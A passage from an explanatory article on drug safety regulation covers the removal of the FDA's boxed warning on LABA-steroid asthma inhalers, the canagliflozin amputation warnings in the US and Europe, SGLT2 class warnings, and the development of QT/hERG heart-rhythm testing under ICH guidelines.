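In February 2010 the FDA imposed restrictions instead. Janet Woodcock, who headed the agency's drug centre, said that the 2003 boxed warning had not dealt adequately with the problem, MDedge reports. Under the new labels, asthma patients were not to use a LABA without a controller medicine such as an inhaled steroid. Doctors were to prescribe a LABA only when a controller alone was not enough, and to stop it, if possible, once the asthma was under control. Children and adolescents who needed both drugs were to use a combination inhaler so that they could not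 skip the steroid. The restrictions did not apply to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease mostly caused by smoking, which doctors also treat with LABAs.

By then, about 95% of asthma patients on a LABA were using a combination inhaler, according to Allergy Notes' *New FDA safety requirements for Long-Acting Beta-Agonists (LABAs)* (2010). The ban on using a LABA without a controller therefore affected at most about one in 20 of these patients. The advice to stop the LABA once asthma was under control affected nearly all of them and had much less evidence behind it. The Medical Letter pointed out that nobody had established that combination inhalers increased deaths, or that stopping the LABA would help the patients using them.

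### Ruling out a doubling of risk

The FDA (2011) then required the manufacturers to run five trials. Four would each enrol 11,700 people aged 12 or over, and the fifth 6,200 children aged 4 to 11. In each trial, patients would take either a steroid with a LABA or the same steroid alone for six months, without knowing which, and researchers would count asthma-related deaths, intubations (the insertion of a breathing tube) and hospital admissions. Because the trials had nearly the same design, an independent committee could pool the results.

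These were non-inferiority trials. As in the heart trials of new diabetes drugs, a treatment passed if the upper end of its confidence interval was below a set margin. The FDA set the margin at a hazard ratio of 2.0 for adults and adolescents and 2.7 for children. A combination inhaler could therefore pass in adults and adolescents with a best estimate of 1.2, as long as the data excluded a doubling of the hazard.

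A tighter margin would have required far larger trials. If the LABA does not change the risk, a trial needs about 87 events for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, but about 1,260 for the same chance of ruling out a 20% increase. The planners expected 0.75% of patients to have an event in six months, so the stricter test would have taken about 170,000 patients for each drug.

Four of the five trials were completed, with 41,297 patients in total. Novartis stopped the fifth, which had enrolled 823 people, when it took Foradil off the US market for reasons unrelated to the trial. In the table, fluticasone, budesonide and mometasone are the steroids.

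| Combination | Patients with an event, combination | Patients with an event, steroid alone | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salmeterol and fluticasone | 34 | 33 | 1.03 | 0.64 to 1.66 |
| formoterol and budesonide | 43 | 40 | 1.07 | 0.70 to 1.65 |
| formoterol and mometasone | 39 | 32 | 1.22 | 0.76 to 1.94 |
| the three trials above, pooled | 116 | 105 | 1.10 | 0.85 to 1.44 |
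| salmeterol and fluticasone, ages 4 to 11 | 27 | 21 | 1.29 | 0.73 to 2.27 |

Every combination passed, although the mometasone trial nearly failed. The pooled result is more informative because it rules out an increase in risk of more than 44%. About 0.6% of patients on a steroid alone had an event, so an increase within that limit would mean at most 26 extra events per 10,000 patients over six months. The trials also showed no sign of the added danger to African Americans that SMART had suggested. Among about 3,400 Black patients, the relative risk was 1.08, though the confidence interval (0.58 to 2.01) just includes a doubling.

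The combinations also worked better than steroids alone. Over six months, 9.8% of adults and adolescents on a combination had an asthma attack serious enough to need steroid tablets or injections, or emergency care, compared with 11.7% on a steroid alone. In children the benefit was smaller and could have been due to chance, so the case for using the combination in children is weaker on both safety and effectiveness.

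On 20 December 2017 the FDA (2017) announced that it had removed the boxed warning from inhalers containing both a LABA and a steroid. Their labels still have an ordinary warning against using a LABA without a steroid for asthma. Inhalers containing only a LABA kept the boxed warning. The Hospitalist reports that FDA officials did not consult an advisory committee because they thought the evidence was so consistent, but they acknowledged that they could not rule out an increase in risk.

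### Deaths too rare to count

The new trials provided almost no information about deaths, which had prompted the boxed warning. *Combined Analysis of Asthma Safety Trials of Long-Acting β2-Agonists* (Busse, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) covered 36,010 adults and adolescents, including those from the abandoned trial. Only two died of asthma, both on a combination. If the combination added no risk, both deaths would still occur in that group one time in four. Three patients were intubated, one on a combination and two on a steroid alone. At that death rate, a trial would need more than a million patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of deaths.

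The finding therefore depends on hospital admissions, which made up nearly all the events. Sceptics can argue that admissions are a poor substitute for deaths, and the SMART results partly support this. In that trial, asthma deaths were more than four times as common on salmeterol, but hospital admissions for any cause were only 11% higher, a difference that could have been due to chance. If LABAs sometimes cause attacks that kill patients before they reach hospital, counting admissions would miss those deaths.

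Suissa and Ariel had raised a different objection in *US Food and Drug Administration-mandated trials of long-acting β-agonists safety in asthma* (2013), while the trials were still running. Many participants were already taking a LABA, so those assigned to a steroid alone had to stop it. If stopping made their asthma worse, the steroid group would have extra hospital admissions, and the combination would look safer than it is. The trials also excluded people with a history of life-threatening asthma, who are the most likely to die of it.

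These objections are sound, and the trials cannot show that a combination leaves the relative risk of death unchanged. They do, however, put an upper bound on the absolute risk. Two deaths among 18,004 patients on a combination are compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 2,500 over six months. In SMART, the rate on salmeterol was about 1 in 1,000 over a similar period. Healthier patients and closer supervision may explain part of the difference, but for people like those in the trials, any remaining danger is small. Observational studies also suggest this. A meta-analysis, *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety*, found that the odds of an asthma admission on both drugs were 0.88 times those on a steroid alone (0.69 to 1.12), though doctors may have chosen different patients for each treatment.

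### A boundary drawn by use

Salmeterol now has a boxed warning when sold alone as Serevent, but not when combined with a steroid in Advair. A warning only on salmeterol would have left out formoterol, while the warning on the whole class included steroid combinations for which the trials found no detectable increase in serious events. The best place for the warning was on long-acting beta agonists taken for asthma without a steroid.

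The evidence for this boundary is partly indirect. None of the required trials included a group on a LABA alone, since that would have exposed patients to a treatment the FDA had already ruled out. The trials therefore did not measure how much protection the steroid provides. The conclusion that it protects patients comes from comparing these trials with SMART, which enrolled different patients and supervised them less closely. For formoterol without a steroid, the warning is still based partly on the drug's similarity to salmeterol.

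Warnings about how to use a drug often fail because patients and doctors don't follow them. A combination inhaler ensures the safer use because the patient cannot take the LABA without the steroid. With separate inhalers, the patient can use only the LABA, the one that brings noticeable relief. The abandoned Foradil trial was the only one of the five to use separate inhalers, so their use has never been properly tested.

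### Fourteen years with the box

Advair carried the boxed warning for about 14 years and Symbicort for about 11. It is unclear how many patients missed out on a useful drug because of it. Advair still ranked fourth in US drug revenue in 2008, five years after the warning was added, according to figures in Formulary Watch.

The trial results give a rough idea of the harm to patients whom the warning deterred from using a combination inhaler. If it kept 100,000 people who needed one on an inhaled steroid alone for a year, and the difference seen over six months continued, about 3,800 more of them would have a serious attack during that year. Most would need steroid tablets rather than hospital admission, and doctors could have prevented some of the attacks by raising the dose of inhaled steroid.

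In 2003, the possible harm from leaving the combinations without a warning looked much larger. If they had carried the same excess risk of death as salmeterol in SMART, there would have been about 140 extra deaths among 100,000 people using them for a year. The FDA had good reason to warn first and test later. Drug Topics' *A Boxed Warning Goes Away* notes that the agency adds boxed warnings far more often than it removes them, and that it removed this one because it had ordered trials that could clear the drugs. The manufacturers could also afford to run the trials because the combinations were still selling well.

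Getting the trials started took the longest. SMART ended in 2003, but the FDA did not require the new trials until 2010, and they began in 2011. The agency could not order such trials until Congress gave it the power in 2007, which accounts for about half of the delay.

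## Canagliflozin and amputations: one finding, two regulators

The diabetes drug canagliflozin had a boxed warning about amputations in the United States from 2017 to 2020. The FDA warned about this drug alone, whereas with the asthma inhalers it had warned about the whole class and narrowed the warning later. The European Medicines Agency had much the same evidence but also put a caution on two related drugs, whose trials had not systematically recorded amputations.

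Canagliflozin is an SGLT2 inhibitor. The kidneys filter sugar out of the blood and then return most of it through a transport protein called SGLT2. SGLT2 inhibitors block this protein, so more sugar leaves in the urine and blood sugar falls without extra insulin. The class also includes dapagliflozin, empagliflozin and ertugliflozin. Ertugliflozin reached the US market after the two agencies had made their decisions about amputation.

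### An unexpected result in a heart trial

The finding came from the CANVAS program, two placebo-controlled trials with 10,142 patients who had type 2 diabetes and either heart disease or a high risk of it. Its main purpose was to measure canagliflozin's effect on the heart, as the FDA then expected of new diabetes drugs. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths were 14% less frequent with canagliflozin than with placebo (95% confidence interval 3% to 25%).

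*Effects of canagliflozin on amputation risk in type 2 diabetes* reports that 187 patients lost a toe or a larger part of a leg. The rate was 6.30 per 1,000 patient-years on canagliflozin and 3.37 on placebo, with a hazard ratio of 1.97 (1.41 to 2.75). About three more patients in every 1,000 had an amputation each year on canagliflozin than on placebo. About 70% of amputations involved only the toes or part of the foot.

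Nobody could explain the increase in amputations. The risk was no higher at 300 mg a day than at 100 mg. Patients with a previous amputation were about 21 times as likely to have another, but canagliflozin raised the risk by a similar proportion in patients with and without that history.

### The same gap, two labels

Canagliflozin's manufacturer had told the European agency about the interim result in March 2016. By July the agency had widened its review to every SGLT2 inhibitor on the European market, because the drugs share a mechanism and the agency could not find a cause specific to canagliflozin.

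The evidence on the other two drugs was incomplete. The European Medicines Agency's *PRAC assessment report* (2017) found no excess of amputations in EMPA-REG, the completed heart trial of empagliflozin, but noted that investigators had not recorded amputations in a structured way. The same was true of DECLARE, the heart trial of dapagliflozin, which was still running. The agency concluded that a class effect "can neither be proven nor disproven". It listed amputation as an identified risk of canagliflozin and a potential risk of the other two.

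Canagliflozin's European label described amputation as an uncommon side effect and told doctors to consider stopping the drug if a patient developed a skin ulcer, bone infection or gangrene. The labels for dapagliflozin and empagliflozin mentioned an increase in amputations with "another SGLT2 inhibitor", said it was not known whether this was a class effect, and advised doctors to counsel patients on routine foot care. The European Medicines Agency also required companies to record amputations, and the foot problems that lead to them, in all trials longer than 12 weeks.

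On 16 May 2017 the FDA (2017) announced that canagliflozin "causes an increased risk" of amputation and would carry a boxed warning. The FDA did not explain in the announcement why it left out the other drugs in the class, and it did not discuss their trials. It had not necessarily ruled out a risk with them, since its programme for studying medical records, the Sentinel Initiative, examined whether it could compare amputations across the class. But a boxed warning on canagliflozin alone could make the other drugs look safe.

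The European agency was right that the other drugs' smaller trials were weak evidence against an amputation risk. Canagliflozin's completed trials outside the CANVAS program had also shown no excess of amputations, so similar trials of dapagliflozin could have missed one too.

EMPA-REG was more informative than the agency acknowledged. *The CANVAS Program*, a review, gives the trial's amputation rate as 6.5 per 1,000 patient-years on both empagliflozin and placebo. At that rate, roughly 135 of the trial's 7,000 or so patients would have had an amputation over about three years. If investigators missed the same share of amputations in both groups, the ratio between the groups would stay about the same. Unequal recording was unlikely because the investigators did not know who was taking the drug. Counting other events as amputations could have hidden a difference, but probably not a doubling.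 The trial was therefore already decent evidence that empagliflozin was less risky than canagliflozin had appeared in CANVAS, while dapagliflozin had no comparable result.

The European caution was still reasonable because everyone with diabetes needs foot care, so it would do little harm if it was wrong. A boxed warning on empagliflozin would have been much harder to justify, because it could have led to deaths by deterring patients like those in the EMPA-REG trial from taking the drug. In that trial, 3.7% of patients on empagliflozin died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 5.9% on placebo, or 22 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients over about three years. Even if the drug had doubled the amputation rate, it would have caused about 20 extra amputations per 1,000 patients over the same period, probably mostly of toes.

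### The boxed warning comes off

CREDENCE, a trial of canagliflozin in 4,401 people with diabetes and kidney disease, did not reproduce the doubling. J&J Medical Connect, the manufacturer's information service for doctors, reports a hazard ratio of 1.11. The table compares this result with those of the two CANVAS trials and a pooled result from four large trials of empagliflozin, with rates per 1,000 patient-years.

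| Trial | Drug | Rate on drug | Rate on placebo | Hazard ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CANVAS | canagliflozin | 5.9 | 2.8 | 2.12 | 1.34 to 3.38 |
| CANVAS-R | canagliflozin | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.10 to 2.93 |
| CREDENCE | canagliflozin | 12.3 | 11.2 | 1.11 | 0.79 to 1.56 |
| four trials, pooled | empagliflozin | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.05 | 0.81 to 1.36 |

DECLARE, which had more than 17,000 patients, found a hazard ratio for amputation of 1.09 with dapagliflozin (0.84 to 1.40). The Medical Letter concluded in 2020 that ertugliflozin had been linked to a higher risk of amputation, but dapagliflozin and empagliflozin had not. In ertugliflozin's heart trial, VERTIS CV, about 2.0% of patients on the drug and 1.6% on placebo had an amputation, a difference that chance could explain.

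Observational studies were less consistent. Peter Ueda and colleagues (2018) compared Swedish and Danish patients starting SGLT2 inhibitors with patients starting GLP-1 drugs. The hazard ratio for amputation was 2.32 (1.37 to 3.91), although only about 1% of the SGLT2 group took canagliflozin. This would point to a class effect, but most of the group took dapagliflozin, so the result is hard to reconcile with the dapagliflozin trial, DECLARE. GLP-1 drugs may also lower the risk of amputation, which would make any drug compared with them look worse.

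Michael Fralick and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison for canagliflozin in American insurance records. The increase in amputations was clearest in people aged 65 or over with cardiovascular disease, whose hazard ratio was 1.73 (1.30 to 2.29). In a study funded by canagliflozin's manufacturer, Patrick Ryan and colleagues (2018) compared the drug directly with other SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio for amputations below the knee was 1.14 (0.67 to 1.93), which is compatible with no difference or with a near doubling of the risk.

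In August 2020 the FDA removed the boxed warning because trials had shown that canagliflozin benefits the heart and kidneys, and because the amputation risk, "while still increased", was lower than the agency had thought, particularly with proper monitoring (FDA, 2020). The FDA had largely cleared the combination asthma inhalers of the harm attributed to them, but it did not clear canagliflozin. Amputation remained among the ordinary warnings on the label, and was still there in the June 2026 version (FDA, 2026).

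The US label for empagliflozin later moved closer to the European position. It had no amputation warning in September 2023, according to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for the drug. A later version, reproduced in Guideline Central's *Empagliflozin (Jardiance) Drug Information*, has one. The warning gives the pooled result in the table and the rates from a kidney disease trial, which were 4.3 per 1,000 patient-years on empagliflozin and 2.9 on placebo. Only 28 patients on the drug in that trial had an amputation, so chance could easily account for the difference. The US label thus gained the warning only after large trials had improved on the poor early evidence and made a big increase in amputations unlikely.

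### Why the results differ

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole excess of amputations in the CANVAS program. When the interim results first raised concern in early 2016, CANVAS-R had recorded only 28 amputations. By the end, 70 of its patients had had one, so most of its data were close to an independent test, and they showed an 80% increase. Chance could still have exaggerated the size of the effect. Investigators in a large trial look at many side effects, and their estimate for the one that stands out is likely to be too high.

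If canagliflozin had the same true effect in the CANVAS program and CREDENCE, results this far apart would occur about one time in 50. Weighting the two results by their precision gives a combined hazard ratio of about 1.5 (1.2 to 1.9). That still suggests a harm, but a smaller one than the FDA described in the boxed warning.

Differences between the patients enrolled do not obviously explain the gap. Among patients on placebo, the amputation rate was more than three times as high in CREDENCE as in the CANVAS program. If canagliflozin mainly endangered people with vulnerable feet, CREDENCE should have shown a larger effect.

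Foot care is a more plausible explanation. In May 2016 the organizers of CREDENCE asked investigators to examine patients' feet at every visit and to interrupt treatment if a patient developed a condition that might lead to amputation. Better foot care alone would help both the canagliflozin and placebo groups. Interrupting treatment could reduce the difference between them, because patients would be off canagliflozin when it was most dangerous. But the committee monitoring CANVAS and CANVAS-R had also called in 2016 for measures to reduce the risk, and CANVAS-R still found an 80% increase. No trial has randomly assigned patients to different foot care, so its effect is uncertain.

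A real difference between the molecules is also possible. Canagliflozin is the least selective of the three drugs in the European review. It is about 158 times as selective for SGLT2 as for SGLT1, a related transporter in the gut and some blood vessels, compared with about 1,200 times for dapagliflozin and 5,000 times for empagliflozin. Dapagliflozin's manufacturer suggested that blocking SGLT1 might contribute to amputations. If so, they would be an off-target effect, mainly of canagliflozin. Canagliflozin's manufacturer preferred an on-target explanation, in which sugar in the urine draws water out of the body and this reduces blood flow to the feet. The European agency pointed out that this would be a class effect.

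Each company favoured the mechanism that made its own drug compare better with its competitors. Neither mechanism explains why the higher dose of canagliflozin was no worse than the lower one. Fluid loss also has most of its noticeable effects in the first three months, whereas amputations continued throughout the trials.

The clinical evidence for a difference is suggestive. Canagliflozin's combined hazard ratio is 1.5 and empagliflozin's is 1.05, so canagliflozin's relative risk is about 1.4 times empagliflozin's, with a confidence interval from roughly 1.0 to 2.0. The gap would be larger based on the CANVAS program alone and almost zero based on CREDENCE alone. Singling out canagliflozin in 2017 was probably right, but the later trials have weakened the case for it.

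### Ketoacidosis and a rare infection

Regulators treated two other harms of SGLT2 inhibitors as class effects with much less hesitation. One is ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids that occurs when the body has too little insulin and burns fat instead of sugar. SGLT2 inhibitors remove sugar through the urine, so the body makes less insulin, or patients inject less, and the body burns more fat. The drugs can also make ketoacidosis harder to recognize, because blood sugar may be much lower than doctors expect.

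In December 2015 the FDA added a warning about ketoacidosis to all the SGLT2 inhibitors then on sale, after finding 73 reports of it. The European agency also lists ketoacidosis as an identified risk of canagliflozin, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin. These reports were more persuasive than reports of amputations would have been, because ketoacidosis with near-normal blood sugar is otherwise unusual. Placebo-controlled trials in type 1 diabetes later confirmed that SGLT2 inhibitors markedly increase the risk of ketoacidosis.

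The other harm is Fournier's gangrene, a bacterial infection that destroys the tissue around the genitals. In August 2018 the FDA (2018) reported 12 cases in people taking SGLT2 inhibitors over about five years. All 12 needed surgery and one died. It found only six cases across several other classes of diabetes drugs over 34 years. Sugar in the urine also encourages genital yeast infections, which affected about 4% of patients on empagliflozin in short trials and 0.9% on placebo. This made a link with a more serious infection plausible.

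Canagliflozin, dapagliflozin and empagliflozin had all been linked to cases. Ertugliflozin had not, but too few people had taken it to tell whether it carried the risk. The FDA put the warning on ertugliflozin's label anyway, because the drug "would be expected to have the same risk". Fifteen months earlier, the agency had not extended the amputation warning to drugs with incomplete data. The difference is defensible, since all four drugs put sugar in the urine, while nobody knew how canagliflozin might cause amputations. Drug Safety Update's *SGLT2 inhibitors* also warned British doctors about the whole class, after a European review in November 2018.

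Yet the evidence that the drugs cause Fournier's gangrene was weaker than the FDA's comparison suggests. About 1.7 million Americans filled a prescription for an SGLT2 inhibitor in 2017. If half were men aged 50 to 79, the normal rate for that group (3.3 per 100,000 a year) would produce about 28 cases a year even if the drugs were harmless, so the 12 reports do not show an excess by themselves. The contrast with older drugs is stronger evidence, especially because five of the 12 patients were women, while all six patients on older drugs were men. But doctors tend to report more side effects when a drug is new.

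DECLARE later recorded one case on dapagliflozin and five on placebo. Six cases are too few to show that the drug is protective, but they don't support a large increase in risk. The warning's main advice to patients is to seek help quickly for pain, swelling and fever, which is sensible even if the drug is not to blame.

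## Heart rhythm deaths and the test now required of every new drug

In the 1990s, some people taking drugs for hay fever, heartburn and infections developed a fatal heart rhythm. Scientists traced it to a channel in heart cells, and companies can measure a drug's effect on that channel before anyone takes the drug. Since 2005, regulators have expected heart-rhythm testing of nearly every new drug that reaches the bloodstream, whatever its class. They could not test canagliflozin's relatives for the cause of amputations because nobody had worked out how canagliflozin might cause them, so they had to wait for large trials.

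### From a blocked channel to a fatal rhythm

A heart muscle cell fires when sodium and calcium ions flow in, and resets when potassium ions flow out. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records both events from the skin. The QT interval is the time from the start of the tall spike, when the main pumping chambers fire, to the end of the broad wave that follows, when they have reset. In a resting adult it is around 400 milliseconds (ms).

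Much of the potassium leaves through a channel called hERG, named after the gene that encodes it. A drug that blocks hERG slows the outflow, so the cells take longer to reset and the QT interval lengthens. Some cells may then fire again too early, which can set off torsade de pointes, a rapid rhythm in which the ECG trace appears to twist around its baseline. Many episodes stop by themselves, though the patient may faint first. About one in five turns into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient dies unless treated promptly.

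For most drugs, blocking hERG is an off-target effect. The channel is unusually easy to block because a wide range of molecules can bind in its central cavity, as *Rehabilitating drug-induced long-QT promoters* describes. A drug's chemical family, target and medical use therefore poorly predict whether it blocks hERG.

### Four drugs with the same fault

Until 1989, doctors associated torsade mainly with drugs for irregular heartbeats, and less often with psychiatric drugs. That autumn, doctors at a naval hospital in Maryland described a case in a patient taking terfenadine, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*. This hay fever antihistamine was so popular that it was a candidate for sale without a prescription.

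Terfenadine blocks hERG strongly, but most patients came to no harm. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that the enzyme CYP3A4 normally converts terfenadine into fexofenadine before much of it reaches the circulation. The antifungal drug ketoconazole, the antibiotic erythromycin and grapefruit juice all inhibit this enzyme, so terfenadine can build up to dangerous levels. Gemfibrozil had a similar effect on cerivastatin.

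Fexofenadine relieves hay fever in the same way as terfenadine but does not share its effect on hERG. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* reports that once fexofenadine was available as a separate drug, the FDA asked terfenadine's manufacturer to withdraw terfenadine. Johnson & Johnson withdrew astemizole, another antihistamine, about a year later.

Terfenadine and fexofenadine differ only at one end of the molecule. They share a chemical family, a target and a use, so a class warning based on any of these would have covered both drugs and discouraged patients from switching to fexofenadine, the safe alternative.

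Cisapride was a drug for heartburn and other stomach complaints. Early studies seemed reassuring, according to *Systematic review*, an assessment of bowel drugs with a similar action. One study of almost 37,000 patients found no clear excess of serious rhythm disorders, but the confidence interval ran from a fivefold reduction to a nearly tenfold increase. Between 1993 and 1999 the FDA received reports of 341 patients with a prolonged QT interval or a serious rhythm disorder, 80 of whom died. More than a third had also taken a drug that inhibits CYP3A4, the enzyme that breaks down cisapride. These reports outweighed the study because torsade de pointes, a serious rhythm disorder, is otherwise very rare. Cisapride left the market in 2000.

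*25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR* lists grepafloxacin, a fluoroquinolone antibiotic, with terfenadine, astemizole and cisapride among drugs withdrawn between 1997 and 2001 because of torsade de pointes. Other fluoroquinolones, including ciprofloxacin, stayed on sale.

The problem extended beyond these four drugs. *Dealing with Global Safety Issues* (Stockbridge, Morganroth and colleagues, 2013) counts 38 drugs withdrawn worldwide between 1990 and March 2006. Ten of them had caused torsade or lengthened the QT interval. Only liver damage accounted for more withdrawals.

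A warning on all antihistamines would have included fexofenadine, which does not lengthen the QT interval, and left out cisapride, which does. Regulators needed to group drugs by whether they lengthen the interval at blood levels patients might reach, which they could determine only by measurement. Doctors could also use this class, unlike the older ones, to see which drugs to avoid combining. Cisapride and an antipsychotic treat different conditions, but a patient who takes both may have two drugs blocking the same channel.

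### Two guidelines

European regulators published the first advice on testing for this effect in 1997. In May 2005 the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, adopted two guidelines for the EU, the United States and Japan. S7B covers laboratory and animal tests, and E14 covers tests in people.

Under S7B, a company exposes cells with hERG channels to a range of drug concentrations and measures how much the drug reduces the current. It also measures the QT interval in animals, which can reveal the drug's effects on other channels or the effects of compounds the body makes from it. Rats and mice are unsuitable because their heart cells reset mainly through a different current.

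A drug's class still matters under S7B. EMA's *The Nonclinical Evaluation of the Potential for Delayed Ventricular Repolarization* (2005), the European edition, names antipsychotics, antihistamines and fluoroquinolones as groups in which some members lengthen the QT interval. A company with a new drug in such a group should consider testing it alongside another drug from the group, but can still show that its own drug differs.

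### The thorough QT study

The main test in people is the thorough QT study, usually done in healthy volunteers before the largest trials. In a common design, each volunteer takes four treatments in random order, with breaks between them: the drug at its intended dose, the drug at a much higher dose, a placebo, and moxifloxacin.

The higher dose reproduces the raised blood levels of patients who take an interacting medicine or have a failing liver or kidney. Without it, a study of terfenadine in healthy people might have found little. The placebo is necessary because the QT interval changes with meals, posture and time of day. Investigators also give moxifloxacin, itself a fluoroquinolone, to check that the study can detect a small change. It lengthens the interval by a small and well-known amount, so if they can't detect its effect, their failure to find one with the new drug means little.

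Investigators record ECGs several times after each dose, including when the drug's blood level peaks. The people who measure the ECGs do not know which treatment each volunteer took. The QT interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so investigators adjust it for heart rate. One common method is to divide the QT interval by the cube root of the time between beats, in seconds. At 75 beats a minute, the beats are 0.8 seconds apart, and a QT interval of 400 ms becomes a corrected interval, or QTc, of about 431 ms.

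For each time point, the investigators subtract the average change in QTc on placebo from the average change on the drug, then take the largest difference. The study is negative, meaning the drug passes, if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is below 10 ms.

The 10 ms limit is meant to give reasonable assurance that the drug's true average effect is no more than about 5 ms. ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), the text of E14, notes that drugs with an effect of 5 ms or less do not appear to cause torsade. The evidence is inconclusive for effects between 5 and 20 ms, and the danger is substantially greater above 20 ms.

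In an invented study of 50 volunteers, two new drugs at their higher doses and moxifloxacin produce these average differences from placebo, in milliseconds:

| Hours after the dose | Drug A | Drug B | Moxifloxacin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Suppose each average has a standard error of 1.5 ms. The upper confidence bound is then about 2.5 ms above the average (1.645 × 1.5). Drug A's largest difference is 5 ms, so its upper bound is 7.5 ms and it passes. Drug B's is 8 ms, which gives an upper bound of 10.5 ms, so it fails even though the best estimate of its effect is below 10 ms. For moxifloxacin, the lower bound is 9.5 ms, well above zero, so the study was sensitive enough for drug A's result to be valid.

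The same drug could pass in a larger study, as in the heart trials of diabetes drugs. With about 113 volunteers, the standard error would fall to 1 ms and drug B's upper bound to 9.6 ms.

A drug that fails the test can still be approved. E14 states that a positive study "does not imply that the drug is pro-arrhythmic", meaning likely to cause a dangerous rhythm. Later trials usually need more ECG monitoring. If a drug fails only at the higher dose, and patients are unlikely to reach the blood levels that dose produces, routine monitoring may be enough. But regulators can refuse a drug that lengthens the interval substantially, especially if patients already have a good alternative.

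Measuring the interval is useful because torsade itself is too rare to count in most trials. Even some of the withdrawn drugs probably caused it in fewer than 1 in 10,000 patients. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company would have to treat about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The diabetes trials needed thousands of patients because they counted heart attacks and strokes themselves.

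A thorough QT study can also justify removing a class warning. Palonosetron, which prevents vomiting, carried restrictions because of its class, and Stockbridge's team reports that the restrictions were removed from its label after a negative study. Ondansetron has the same target and use, but its own study confirmed the concern raised by spontaneous reports, so the two drugs needed separate decisions.

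### Fewer withdrawals, and an unknown number of lost drugs

Companies withdrew no new drugs for heart rhythm risks between 2005 and at least 2021, according to *25 Years of Cardiac Ion Channel QSAR*. But propoxyphene, an older painkiller dating from 1957, left the market in 2010, as listed in *Toward a broader view of mechanisms of drug cardiotoxicity*.

This is an impressive change after ten withdrawals in about 16 years, and testing is the most plausible explanation. But there is no comparison group of drugs approved without the tests. Torsade reports to the FDA also levelled off after about 2001 instead of falling, perhaps because older drugs remained in use and doctors had become better at recognizing the rhythm. Stockbridge and colleagues, some of whom worked at the FDA, add that authorities must not keep a recently approved drug on the market for fear of exposing flaws in their own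 guidelines.

The downside of this testing is harder to measure because it includes drugs that never reached patients. In the 18 months to November 1999, after the European advice appeared, one large company found that 11 of its experimental compounds affected the QT interval. It dropped eight and slowed work on the other three. Nobody knows how many of the eight would have caused torsade.

Some probably would not have, because hERG block is a sensitive marker but not a specific one. Verapamil, a long-established drug for angina and high blood pressure, blocks hERG strongly but does not seem to cause torsade. It also blocks calcium channels, so less positive charge enters the cell while potassium is leaving slowly. Ranolazine, another angina drug, lengthens the QT interval but also reduces a late inflow of sodium, which has a similar protective effect. A company that judged candidates by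 hERG alone might have rejected both drugs.

Even a good test can lead companies to discard more safe drugs than dangerous ones. Suppose 5 of every 100 candidates would cause torsade, and a laboratory test flags all 5 along with 15 others. A company that drops every flagged candidate loses three harmless drugs for each dangerous one it avoids. Regulators don't require this, since E14 allows for further study and for weighing a drug's benefits. But the company pays for the further study, and may prefer to develop a different molecule.

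### Better use of the same measurements

Taking the largest of several differences makes a drug look slightly worse than it is. In the invented study, if the errors at the four time points were independent, a drug with no effect would still show a largest difference of about 1.5 ms on average. Concentration-response modelling avoids this by using all the measurements together. Researchers plot each change in QTc against the drug's concentration in the blood at that moment and fit a line or curve.

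Suppose the line rises by 2 ms for every 100 ng of drug per mL of blood, and the highest concentration expected in patients, including those taking an interacting drug, is 200 ng/mL. The predicted effect is then 4 ms. The drug passes if the upper bound of the two-sided 90% confidence interval at that concentration is below 10 ms. This is the same standard as before, because a two-sided 90% interval and a one-sided 95% interval have the same upper bound.

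Since ICH revised its advice in December 2015, companies can use these models as the main evidence instead of the comparison at each time point. The data can come from the early trials every drug goes through, so a company may not need a separate thorough QT study. It can also omit moxifloxacin if volunteers reached blood levels of about twice the highest expected in patients. The method is less reliable if the effect lags behind the blood level, or if a compound the body makes from the drug also affects the heart.

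In 2013, after a workshop organized by the FDA, an international group launched the Comprehensive In Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), which tests drugs on several heart channels and combines the results in a computer model of a heart cell. CiPA could distinguish a drug that only blocks hERG from one, such as verapamil, whose other actions offset the block.

In 2022 ICH adopted questions and answers that gave laboratory and animal results a larger role in interpreting human data. This helps most with drugs too toxic to give to healthy volunteers or to test at high doses, such as many cancer treatments. A company can combine a limited study in patients with a negative hERG test and a negative animal study. The document also recommends standard methods to make hERG results comparable, including testing cells at close to body temperature.

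The newest version is FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026), published in October 2026 after ICH adopted it in August. It explains how to calculate a safety margin for hERG block. Suppose a drug blocks half the current at a concentration of 3,000 units, its highest expected blood level is 1,000 units, and 5% of the drug in the blood is not bound to proteins and so is free to act. The free level is 50 units, so the margin is 3,000 divided by 50, or 60. The company then compares this margin with those of reference drugs that have a known risk of torsade and were tested by the same method.

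The 2026 guidance also lets companies replace the standard hERG or animal test with another method, such as a computer simulation, if they can show that it is good enough. Testing other channels remains optional. A company with a drug like verapamil therefore has a recognized way to argue that hERG block overstates the danger, if it chooses to pay for the work.

Class membership matters somewhat more again under the new guidance, which groups medicines by how likely they are to interact directly with hERG. Ordinary small molecules need testing because they can enter a heart cell and reach the channel's inner cavity. Antibodies are too large to do this and are generally exempt, as are certain medicines made from short strands of genetic material. Medicines whose potential to interact with hERG is unknown generally need testing, though regulators can reclassify them as evidence accumulates.

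The exemptions are safer than exempting all antihistamines would have been, because they depend on whether a medicine can reach the place where the harm begins. An antibody still needs a thorough QT study if its mechanism or other data suggest a danger to heart rhythm. Some cancer medicines attach a small toxic molecule to an antibody. If the two separate in the blood, the company has to assess each part, and the small molecule may need the full set of tests even if the antibody is exempt.

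## How publicity about one drug distorts the reports on it and its relatives

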